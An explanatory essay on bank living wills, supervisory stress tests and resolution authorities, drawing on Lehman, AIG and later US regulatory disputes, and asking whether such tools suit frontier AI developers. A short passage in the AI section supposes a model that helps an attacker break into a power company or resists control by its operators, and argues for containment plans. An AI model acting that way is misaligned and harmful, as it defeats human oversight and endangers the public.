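# Bank living wills and stress tests as models for AI crisis planning

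## What do living wills, stress tests and resolution authorities do?

A living will, or resolution plan, is a document in which a large bank sets out how it could fail in an orderly way. In a supervisory stress test, a regulator calculates how much such a bank would lose in an imagined severe shock and how much capital it would have left. A resolution authority is a public body with the legal power to take over a failing financial firm and wind it down or restructure it, which regulators call resolution. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments spent public money on banks that they did not dare let fail. Afterwards, the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries made these three tools part of ordinary bank regulation. AI companies have no equivalent duties. Whether they should depends partly on how banks fail and why those failures matter to people other than the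 banks' owners and lenders.

### Why a large bank cannot simply go bankrupt

When an ordinary company cannot pay its debts, it goes to a bankruptcy court. The court stops creditors from collecting while somebody works out what the business is worth, and then the company sells its assets or reorganises. The owners lose their money first and the lenders next. The process can take years, but customers go to other companies, and few people outside a furniture maker, for example, suffer much from the wait.

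A bank cannot wait, because it funds loans that borrowers repay over years or decades largely with deposits and short-term borrowing that can be withdrawn in a day. Take a bank with $90 of loans and $10 of cash. It owes its depositors $90, and the remaining $10 is its capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. If borrowers default on $4 of loans, capital falls to $6 and the depositors lose nothing. If instead nobody defaults but a rumour leads depositors to ask for $50 back, the bank hands over its $10 of cash and has to sell loans quickly to raise the other $40. If buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $50 of loans, and the $10 loss wipes out its capital. In a run like this, depositors who expect others to withdraw do best by withdrawing early, even when the bank's loans are sound.

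A large bank's failure can also harm its customers and other financial firms. People keep their wages in bank accounts and firms pay suppliers through them, so a court that froze the bank's debts would freeze its customers' money too. Other financial firms that have lent to the bank or traded with it may then fail as well. Regulators call services critical operations if their sudden loss would seriously harm people outside the firm. They call a firm systemically important if it is so large or connected that its failure would damage the wider financial system.

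Most banks are neither that large nor that connected. Ruth Smith, who runs resolution at the Bank of England, writes in *Planning to fail* (2026) that UK firms with total assets of up to £25 billion are likely candidates for a modified insolvency. The deposit insurance scheme pays protected depositors promptly or moves their accounts to another bank, and the rest of the firm then goes through the courts like any other company.

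### September 2008

When Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on the price of something else). Fleming and Sarkar write in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that its managers avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they believed that planning would bring it about, and hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before the filing. A late plan for an orderly wind-down allowed six months and assumed help from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, which refused on 14 September. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner reported that the abruptness of the filing may have cost Lehman's estate as much as $75 billion. Losses on derivatives make up a large part of that figure, but Fleming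 and Sarkar note another view that these losses were not substantial, because the court later threw out some of the trading partners' overstated claims.

The effect on everybody else is less in doubt. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund that investors used much like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and winds up failed banks, reports that investors had pulled roughly $310 billion out of American money market funds by the end of the week, or 15 percent of the total (FDIC 2011). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, described how the run reached funds that held no Lehman debt, because investors feared that other investors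 would leave first. According to the commission's *Crisis and Panic*, the panic threatened the payments system on which credit and debit cards rely.

One day later, the authorities took the opposite course with American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer. A credit rating cut had obliged AIG to give its trading partners another $8.6 billion in collateral. AIG did not have that much and apparently could not raise it, according to Suska's *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*. The Federal Reserve (2008) authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, citing the danger of a "disorderly failure", and the US government received a 79.9 percent stake in the company. The loan gave AIG time to sell businesses in an orderly way. Lawyers have since questioned both decisions. Suska reports a dispute over whether the Federal Reserve had the authority to lend to Lehman, and calls the AIG loan legally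 suspect.

The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes two options at the time, which were to let an unprepared firm go through bankruptcy or to bail it out with government money. A government would not choose either outcome.

Bailouts also make the next failure more likely. Jarque and Price (2015), in *Living Wills*, trace the problem to official support for the bank Continental Illinois in 1984 and other interventions from the 1970s onwards. Creditors who expect a rescue have little reason to monitor how a bank uses their money or to charge it more for taking risks. The bank then takes larger risks, some go wrong, and the government steps in again. Economists call this moral hazard. Nobody will believe a government's promise to stop bailouts if the only alternative is another Lehman, since officials in a panic would have every reason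 to break that promise. The promise is believable only if a bank's failure is tolerable, and the three tools are meant to make it so.

### The plan, the test and the authority

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, requires large banks to write living wills. The biggest and most complex must file one every other year and most others every three years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans*. The eight largest American banks and 56 foreign banks were among those that filed in July 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) released the public sections of their plans the following month. Much of a plan is an inventory that, according to Jarque and Price, includes the firm's business units and subsidiaries, how they depend on one another, and which computer systems support which operations, among other items. The plan also sets out a strategy for the firm's failure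 that covers how much capital it would need, how much its parts would sell for, and how long each step would take. Regulators review the plan and, if they do not find it credible, can order changes to the bank itself. A separate document, the recovery plan, explains how a firm would survive severe stress.

Lehman's managers feared that preparing for bankruptcy would frighten their creditors. Requiring every large bank to file a plan on a fixed timetable largely removes that worry, because filing no longer signals that a bank is in trouble. Jarque and Price offer two reasons why lenders had not insisted on such plans themselves, given how much they stood to lose. Lenders who expected a bailout had no need of a plan, and those who did not expect one would still have ignored the harm that a failure does to everyone else, since they would not bear it. The second reason would apply even without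 bailouts, to any firm whose collapse mostly hurts outsiders.

Officials may not be able to follow a living will in a real crisis. Suska, who defends living wills, concedes that no one can expect the world's most complex firms to foresee their own bankruptcy well enough to write a plan that officials could carry out as written. He supports them for more modest benefits, such as giving regulators better information and pushing executives to think about failure at all.

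Stress tests examine banks before they fail. Each year the regulator invents a severe recession, estimates what each large bank would earn and lose in it, and calculates how much capital would remain. In results published on 24 June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 large banks would lose more than $708 billion in a hypothetical global recession. Their capital would fall by 1.6 percentage points in aggregate but stay above the required minimum. These results cover only one imagined recession, and a bank can fail in other ways.

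A bank's stress test result normally determines the size of its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold against potential losses, as a Reuters report in the Miami Herald explained. For the 2026 round, however, the Federal Reserve decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments, according to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026).

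The resolution authority acts when a bank has failed or is about to. In the United States this is the FDIC, which has resolved failed insured banks for more than 75 years. Once a regulator appoints it as receiver, it takes over the rights of the shareholders, directors and officers, and it can sell the bank without their approval or a court's. It can also set up a bridge bank, which temporarily keeps the failed bank's services running while the FDIC looks for a buyer. In 2008 the FDIC had these powers over insured banks but not over companies like Lehman or AIG. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act filled this gap with the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. In 2011 the FDIC argued that with such powers it could have kept markets calmer and left Lehman's ordinary creditors with substantially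 more than they stood to get from the bankruptcy. The agency was making the case for its own new authority, and its claim can't be tested.

In Britain the Bank of England is the resolution authority. For the largest firms it plans a bail-in, which means writing down the failing firm's debt or converting it into shares, so that creditors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. Smith stresses that none of this is meant to save the firm; shareholders can lose everything while the cash machines keep working. *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) is the international standard, which the Financial Stability Board first adopted in 2011 to guide national regulators. Under it, authorities should likewise be able to resolve firms without exposing taxpayers to loss, and keep vital economic functions running as they do so.

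Each tool is weak without the others. A living will sets out how a bank can fail, but it needs a resolution authority outside the bank to carry it out, because the bank's managers may keep hoping it will survive. On 14 September, the day before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, its managers still thought they would have six months. Without a plan, the authority would have to find out over a weekend which of several hundred subsidiaries processes the payments. Both the plan and the authority also need losses to fall on someone other than the taxpayer, so regulators make banks hold capital in advance, and in some cases extra debt suitable for bail-in. Stress tests show how much loss a bank can bear, which helps regulators decide how much capital is enough. US law complicates this arrangement by making banks plan for ordinary bankruptcy and treating the Orderly Liquidation Authority as a fallback,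 although Jarque and Price expect the plans to be useful to the FDIC in that case too.

### AI developers and the companies that supply them

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Much of that power comes from compute providers, companies that supply the data centres and chips used to train and run AI models. Microsoft and Amazon are large compute providers, and Google is both a provider and a developer.

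Such a developer could fail in two ways. The first is insolvency. Suppose hospitals and software firms rely on its model for their daily work, and the developer can no longer pay for its data centres. A banker would recognise most of this situation, because the developer has creditors to pay, provides services that outsiders need, and owns a valuable asset, the model's weights, that somebody might buy.

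The developer could also be solvent while its model causes or threatens serious harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into a power company's systems or by resisting control by the people who run it. In that case, keeping the model in service may be dangerous. More capital would help the developer pay damages, but it would not recover a stolen copy of the weights. The developer needs a containment plan, which is a protocol written in advance for restricting or shutting down the model. The compute provider may have to help carry it out.

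Either kind of failure can cause the other. A serious accident could drive away customers and investors until the developer runs out of money, and a developer short of cash could cut back its security or sell its model weights to a careless buyer. The two still require different preparations, and the banking tools were developed to deal with financial losses.

Governments made banks write living wills and undergo regular stress tests only after paying to rescue them. Which of these requirements could governments impose on frontier AI developers and compute providers before a crisis?

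## How does a bank's living will work?

The living will is probably the easiest of the three tools to copy in another industry, because a government only has to order firms to write a document and pay officials to read it. It is harder to tell whether the document does any good. American regulators have argued about that since they received the first plans in 2012, and one of them now wants most of the work to stop.

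Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires living wills from bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks and their sister businesses) with at least $250 billion in total assets, and from some with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Each company must explain how it could go through bankruptcy within a reasonable time and without serious harm to American financial stability. The eight largest file every two years, alternating between full plans and shorter "targeted" ones, as the Federal Reserve (2024) and the FDIC explained in a letter to Citigroup. A targeted plan updates the main financial estimates and answers questions the regulators have picked in advance. Some smaller or less complex firms file only an abbreviated plan every three years, according to the Federal Reserve.

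A bank can be excused from these requirements and later have to meet them again. New rules in 2019 excused American Express from filing, but it had to start again after it moved up a size category in August 2024 (American Express, 2025).

Every plan has a public section and a confidential one. Citigroup's public section (2025) includes chapters on its operational preparedness and its main risks. Suska writes that the confidential versions reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, and that JPMorgan Chase claimed in 2015 that more than a thousand of its employees worked on its plan.

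### What goes into a plan

The largest banks generally plan for only the parent company to go bankrupt. Before it files, the parent passes its spare cash and capital down to its subsidiaries. Its shareholders and bondholders then take the losses in bankruptcy court, while the subsidiaries stay open until they are sold or wound down.

For this to work, the bank has to know which subsidiaries carry out its critical operations and what those subsidiaries need from one another. Suppose a bank's payments business belongs to a subsidiary in New York, but the software runs in a data centre leased by a British subsidiary, and a third company in India employs the engineers. If the British subsidiary closes, the New York subsidiary can no longer process payments, even though it is solvent. The bank has to find links like this and deal with them before a crisis, for example by moving the lease or by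 rewriting contracts so that suppliers cannot cancel them when the parent files for bankruptcy.

The bank also estimates how much cash and capital its subsidiaries would need after the parent goes bankrupt. Regulators call these estimates the "resolution liquidity execution need" and the "resolution capital execution need". Two related measures cover what the bank sets aside beforehand and where in the group it keeps it. Location matters because the Japanese authorities, for example, might not let a Japanese subsidiary send cash to a British one.

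These estimates help the bank decide when the parent should file for bankruptcy. Suppose that a bank has $100 billion in cash, that customers and lenders are withdrawing $10 billion a day, and that its subsidiaries would need $60 billion after the filing. The directors have four days to file before cash falls below what the subsidiaries would need. If they wait ten days, there will be no cash left to carry out the plan. The bank therefore sets governance triggers, which are levels of cash and capital at which managers must alert the board, prepare the court papers and then ask the directors to decide on bankruptcy.

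A trigger can come too late if the bank underestimates how much its subsidiaries will need. If the subsidiaries in this example need $80 billion, the parent should have filed after two days, and by the fourth day it is $20 billion short.

Finally, the bank has to remove obstacles that would slow down an orderly failure, and derivatives are among the worst. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from ending their contracts and seizing assets, but the law exempted Lehman's derivatives partners, and most rushed to end theirs. Most of these contracts had no published price, so the two sides had to work out from each contract who owed what. In one case that Suska describes, Lehman claimed $484 million from a trading partner that claimed $217 million from Lehman. A large bank now has to be able to show how it would close or transfer its derivatives, and what that would cost.

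Foreign governments are another obstacle. The agencies asked Citigroup to identify the official approvals it would need in each country that mattered to its plan, how it would get them and what might stand in the way. They also expect banks to keep their legal structure simple enough to take apart, which they call "legal entity rationalization".

### Plans for the insured bank, and plans for survival

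The FDIC has a separate rule for insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A section 165(d) plan covers the whole group and assumes ordinary bankruptcy, in which the company's managers have a recognised role. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and runs the process outside bankruptcy, so the bank's plan is mostly information for the FDIC. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the FDIC introduced the rule in 2012 to help it resolve banks efficiently and judge how much a failure might cost.

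Some of the smaller banks under this rule send a more limited "informational filing". Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the insured banks inside the eight largest groups file in the years when their parents do not. Regulators therefore get a plan from each group every year, either from the parent or from its insured banks.

A recovery plan describes how a bank would survive heavy losses, for example by selling certain businesses or raising new capital. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used to require these plans from large banks. It recently withdrew its guidelines because it considered the plans duplicative and speculative, according to *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*, a memo by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

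### Shortcomings, deficiencies and sanctions

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC classify problems in a living will, or section 165(d) plan, as shortcomings or deficiencies. A shortcoming is a weakness that raises questions about whether the plan would work, and the bank normally has until its next plan to fix it. A deficiency is serious enough to make the plan "not credible" or unable to support an orderly bankruptcy, and the bank must submit a corrected version. If that version also fails, the agencies can impose higher capital or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If the bank still has not fixed the problem two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business. Both agencies must agree before imposing any of these measures, and they have never ordered a sale.

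They came closest in April 2016, when they found that the plans of five of the eight largest banks did not meet the legal standard: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The reasons varied by bank, but they concerned the practical parts of a plan, such as cash estimates, triggers, shared services and legal structure. JPMorgan, for instance, lacked adequate models for estimating how much cash its subsidiaries would need. Wells Fargo had deficiencies in its governance, shared services and legal structure.

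Four of the banks corrected their plans by the October deadline. Wells Fargo fixed only the governance problems in its plan, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities and acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of its nonbank and brokerage businesses if it failed again. Its revised plan passed in April 2017, and the restrictions ended.

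The banks also had a grievance. Gould (2026), the head of the OCC, says in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* that the agencies told banks to skip the 2014 round, received the next plans in July 2015, and then failed those plans against expectations they had never made public. If he is right, some of the 2016 failures are better evidence that banks misjudged what the regulators wanted than that they were unprepared.

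That complaint is harder to make about the 2024 findings, because by then the regulators were testing what banks could do. They gave Citigroup market conditions that differed from those in its 2023 plan and asked it to simulate winding down its derivatives. The bank had to produce one set of results quickly and another after its staff had time to check the numbers. Its systems could not take in the new assumptions, and unreliable data made its estimates of the cash and capital it would need "materially inaccurate". The triggers depend on these estimates, so a bank that can calculate them only for the crisis in its plan may file too late in a different one.

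The agencies had already found a shortcoming in the data behind Citigroup's 2021 plan. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said at the time that "resolvability is about capabilities, not just passing a paper test", as Banking Exchange's *Regulators Tell Citigroup to Address Data Management Issues* reported. The two agencies disagreed about how serious the weakness in the 2023 plan was. The FDIC considered it a deficiency, while the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, which is less serious. Without a joint finding of a deficiency, Citigroup faced only the consequences of a shortcoming.

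Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan also had weaknesses in their derivatives planning. The agencies closed all four cases on 22 May 2026 and found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks or of 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking organizations* (2026). Some of the improvements sound substantial. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan can now change the economic conditions in its simulations and that Goldman can sort its derivatives by trade and by trading partner. Citigroup built a new forecasting system, which its own risk managers and internal auditors tested, according to the agencies' letter to the bank.

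This was the first round in which none of the eight banks received a shortcoming, according to the longer text of the Moore & Van Allen memo on Mondaq. The memo also notes that the agencies gave far less detailed instructions for the next plans and had fewer staff and resources for supervision. The banks had probably improved, but the regulators had also become less demanding, and the published results do not show how much each change contributed.

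Similarly, in the autumn round, the agencies questioned on 29 September whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no deficiency in it or in the other 14 plans under review (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

### Do the plans make banks simpler?

Defenders of living wills often argue that writing the plan matters more than the finished plan. Executives who have to explain how their bank would be broken up may discover that it cannot be, and simplify the bank before a crisis.

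Even Gould, an opponent who used to draft living wills for banks, says the agencies' expectations have caused holding companies "to reshape and reform their organizations". He thinks this was a mistake, because a structure that suits a bank's failure can make the bank less efficient at serving customers. In their 2024 letter, the regulators likewise credit Citigroup with a process for checking whether each of its legal entities still has a business purpose, and with identifying parts of the group it could sell.

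Neither account shows how much simpler the banks became, or what they would have done anyway. Citigroup's managers were already talking publicly about simplifying the company, and the agencies welcomed this without claiming credit for it. Even a large fall in the number of subsidiaries would not prove that a bank had become simpler, since it could still run every payment through one fragile computer system. There is better evidence that living wills lead banks to fix specific weaknesses. In 2023 four of the largest banks had weaknesses in how they modelled the winding down of their derivatives, and three years later they had fixed them because regulators made them do so.

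A credible living will should make a bank's funding more expensive, because investors can no longer count on a rescue. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) compared banks under the living will rules with weighted combinations of firms whose funding costs had previously moved similarly. It estimated that the rules raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10 percent of its total funding costs. The effect was larger at banks that had looked systemically important beforehand, as one would expect if investors had come to doubt a rescue.

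The increase has other possible explanations. Most of it came from the cost of equity, although rescues tend to protect lenders more than shareholders. Investors may have expected the new rules to reduce profits. Large banks also faced many other new regulations in those years, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate. The study is decent evidence that markets took the living will rules seriously, but it cannot show that banks became simpler or that the plans would work.

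### The case for cutting back

Gould made the case for pulling back at a meeting of banking lawyers in January 2026. His view matters because he also sits on the FDIC's board. Much of his criticism draws on his experience of being hired by banks to check the models behind their cash and capital estimates. He says these models rest heavily on assumptions and lack the rigour of other financial models. He describes the finished plans as the product of a compliance exercise, too long and inaccessible for anyone dealing with a failing bank. He adds that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan when it failed in 2023.

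He also objects to how the agencies made the rules. They introduced the cash and capital measures in guidance and feedback letters, which are not supposed to bind anyone. Banks obeyed because the agencies could ultimately break them up. The agencies asked for public comment on the 2016 guidance only in 2018, after the banks had followed it in their 2017 plans.

Gould is harsher about the FDIC's rule for insured banks. Congress explicitly ordered the section 165(d) plans, but the FDIC based its own rule on general powers. He thinks the agency is handing its main job to the banks it may have to close, and that the money would be better spent on improving how it auctions failed banks. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over fifteen years, and he worries that planning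 contributed to this. The timing gives him little support, because by his own account the costs began to rise at the start of the financial crisis, several years before the FDIC received its first plan.

After the 2023 failures, the FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency was not ready enough to resolve large regional banks. In his speech, Gould quotes this as evidence against the plans, but he acknowledges in a footnote that the inspector general wanted the FDIC to improve the insured banks' plans and blamed their weakness partly on a pause in filing between 2018 and 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them. The plans may have done little good in 2023 because the FDIC had neglected them.

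The Financial Stability Board has been less sceptical than Gould and has restated its support for resolution planning, according to Patomak's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*. Most of Gould's speech also does not undermine Suska's argument that planning has modest benefits even if nobody can follow the plan. Gould's complaint about assumptions arguably supports the kind of test that Citigroup failed, in which regulators changed the assumptions to see what would happen.

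For section 165(d) plans, Gould suggests one submission every five to ten years. That would save a lot of work, but banks change faster than that. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed, FDIC release 'living wills' for 15 large banks* (2025) reported that Capital One had to send regulators an interim update in 2025 after it bought Discover, another large lender. A longer cycle would need a reliable way to catch such changes between plans.

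So far, most of the changes have affected the FDIC's rule. In April 2025 the agency waived content it considered speculative or of low value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). On 25 June 2026 its board proposed to relax the rule much further. KPMG (2026) reports that the proposal would put every covered bank on a three-year cycle and end the shorter updates that banks send in between. The FDIC would also stop judging whether a plan is credible and check only that the bank had supplied the required information. The proposal would remove more than half of the required content, along with the public section, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*.

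Gould voted for the proposal, which he called "a meaningful step in the right direction" in the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026). The FDIC took comments until 31 August, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). If the FDIC adopts the rule as proposed, it will have more focused information about how each bank operates, but outsiders will see none of it and the agency will give up its power to reject a plan as unrealistic.

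The section 165(d) rule has not changed. Gould accepts that the requirement must stay because Congress wrote it into law, but in May he abstained from the FDIC's vote on the latest feedback letters. In a statement (OCC, 2026), he called the process behind them "extralegal" and said the failure of one of the largest banks would almost certainly not go according to plan. Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters and Resolution-Related Reforms* that he expected to discuss changes with the Federal Reserve. The eight largest banks' next full plans are due in 2027.

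## How does a bank stress test work, and when has it misled?

Regulators stress-test banks so that a weak one can raise capital before it fails and its living will is needed. American regulators ran their first such test in early 2009, when several large banks were already in serious trouble.

### The test of 2009

By then investors no longer trusted the banks to know their own mortgage losses, and many banks could not give a credible figure. Investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise capital. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the US Treasury at the time, describes what officials did next.

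The Treasury and the Federal Reserve picked the 19 firms they considered most systemically important. They imagined a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices, and estimated what share of each type of loan would go bad. They projected total losses of about $600 billion at the firms over 2009 and 2010. In May 2009 the regulators published each firm's results. Ten firms had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months.

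Publishing such results was risky. If a regulator announces that a bank is short of capital and nobody will supply it, depositors and lenders have good reason to withdraw their money. This risk may tempt a regulator to run a mild test, and investors may suspect that the test was mild. In 2009, however, a firm that could not find private investors could turn to the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a bank rescue fund for which Congress had already provided public money. Officials could therefore report a shortage of capital without setting off a run. They also had a reason to be strict, because the fund had already put just under $190 billion into 18 of the 19 firms.

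Nine of the ten firms found private money by the deadline. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr calls the test remarkably successful, but he was part of the team that ran the rescue. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending heavily, so the recovery can't be credited to the test alone.

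### How the annual test works

The Dodd-Frank Act turned this emergency exercise into a regular one for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The largest take part every year and the smaller ones every other year.

The Federal Reserve starts by writing a scenario. In good years, borrowers look safer than they are, so it always sets peak unemployment at 10 percent or more, which makes the imagined downturn steeper when the real economy is strong. In the 2026 scenario, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) June results, unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and share prices fell by 58 percent. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner.

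The Federal Reserve then runs the scenario and detailed data from each bank through its own models, which estimate the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. In 2026, it projected $708 billion in losses, including roughly $200 billion from credit cards and $160 billion from business loans. The models leave out contagion, the extra damage when several large banks get into trouble at once. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argues that regulators should compensate by choosing cautious assumptions elsewhere.

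Regulators then calculate the effect on capital, which they express as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. In the 2026 test, this ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent for the 32 banks together, compared with a legal minimum of 4.5 percent.

Finally, the result determines how much capital the bank must hold above that minimum. Sullivan & Cromwell give the formula for this stress capital buffer:

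*Buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends*

Suppose a bank has $26 billion of capital and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 13.0 percent. In the test's scenario, it loses $15 billion on its loans and earns $8 billion after expenses, so its capital falls to $19 billion and its ratio to 9.5 percent. It also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

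*Buffer = 13.0 − 9.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 percent*

With the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank needs a ratio of at least 8.5 percent, or $17 billion of capital. The largest banks must add a surcharge for their size and complexity. A bank that drops into its buffer can stay open, but the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The buffer must be at least 2.5 percent, so a bank of this size needs at least $5 billion above the minimum even if it loses nothing in the scenario.

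Under rules adopted in September 2026, the Federal Reserve will average the results of the last two tests for banks that took part in both, starting in 2028, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. If the example bank's ratio fell by 3.5 points in one test and 2.5 points in the next, with the same planned dividends, its buffer would be 3.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent under the old method. Averaging would also delay an increase after a bad result.

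Before 2020, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from paying dividends if its capital fell too far in the scenario or if its managers planned badly for losses. Banks complained that the judgement about planning was subjective. The Federal Reserve then moved that judgement into ordinary supervision and adopted the formula. Barr now thinks this made the test less useful, because it left regulators less room to consider what was unusual about a particular bank.

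Large banks' capital ratios have more than doubled since the financial crisis, from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent or more. Barr gives the stress tests part of the credit. Regulators also tightened the ordinary capital rules during that time, but the buffer does give a bank a financial reason to care about its stress test result.

### Banks that passed and then failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages, took stress tests long before the big banks did. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, set up its test in 2002, and the law required it to publish the full model and scenarios. Both companies passed, but the government took control of them on 7 September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money. Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two congressional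 committees that oversee banking, give this account in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

Both they and Barr cite a study of the case by the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who found two main faults. The regulator had assumed too mild a fall in house prices, and it had left its model of mortgage defaults unchanged for years while lenders made riskier loans to different borrowers.

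European regulators had a worse experience, because their tests were meant to calm a crisis already under way. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven, which together needed only €3.5 billion in capital. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue worth €85 billion, largely because of its banks. The Irish central bank ran a tougher test, and in March 2011 it told the same two banks to raise €18.5 billion.

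The next European test, in July 2011, covered 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined capital shortage of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had a capital ratio of 10.4 percent after the hypothetical recession, more than twice the 5 percent pass mark. By October it could no longer fund itself. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

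Investors in those years mainly feared that a eurozone government would default, but regulators did not include a default in either scenario. In 2010 they applied losses to the government bonds that banks held for trading and ignored the larger amount that banks intended to keep. The tests also measured capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that it relied on short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing.

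Europe also lacked the public backstop that the United States had in 2009. No common European fund could put capital directly into a bank, and some governments could barely borrow for themselves. A regulator who found a very large capital shortfall at a bank could not have said who would cover it. This may help explain why the reported shortfalls were so small, although it does not prove that anyone deliberately understated them.

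American scenarios had a different gap. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios have generally included falling rates. Falling rates help a bank that owns many bonds, since older bonds that pay more interest become more valuable. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year government bond rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. If a bank held $100 billion of bonds whose price moves by about 6 percent for each point change in rates, that fall would add about $11 billion to their value, and a rise of the same size would reduce it by about as much.

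Interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and 2023, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after losses on its bonds. The bank had not yet had to take the stress test, but a scenario with falling rates would have made those bonds look like a strength. The Federal Reserve later ran extra scenarios, including one that combined high inflation with a weak economy, but did not use them to set capital requirements.

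### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test is a partial remedy for badly chosen scenarios. It starts from the firm's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. British regulators have required banks to run these tests since 2010.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example also owned the $100 billion of bonds. It has $26 billion of capital and a legal minimum of $9 billion, so it can lose $17 billion before breaching the minimum. The imagined recession costs it only $7 billion. In a reverse test, its managers would have to find something that could cost $17 billion, and the bonds are an obvious place to look. A rise in interest rates of about three percentage points would cut their value by $18 billion. If depositors then withdrew enough money to make the bank sell the bonds, it would breach the minimum even though no borrower had defaulted.

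The exercise has no fixed scenario, so a bank also gains little by preparing for a particular one. But every bank fails if the shock is large enough, which makes it hard to turn the answer into a capital requirement. Somebody still has to judge whether a three-point rise is likely enough to worry about. The bank's managers usually run the exercise, and they can choose a cause of failure so far-fetched that nobody expects them to act on it. Regulators would have to challenge such answers, much as they did when they gave Citigroup new market conditions for its living will.

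### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years the Federal Reserve published a general description of its models but withheld the details a bank would need to predict its own result. In a 2019 rule, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that more disclosure could make the test more credible, but noted warnings that banks might then reverse-engineer it.

Banks have found ways to improve their results even without those details. According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s bought contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they reduced projected losses at some banks by billions of dollars. They would have offered little protection, because they were short-term and would have become extremely expensive to renew as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with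 the practice.

A published model makes this easier. Suppose the model projects losses of 4 percent on some type of loan, while the banks' own records suggest 7 percent. A bank that makes $10 billion of these loans is required to hold about $300 million less capital than it should. If several banks notice, they will all make more of these loans and may get into trouble together. Banks might also stop developing their own ways of measuring risk and copy the regulator's, a danger that Barr calls a "model monoculture".

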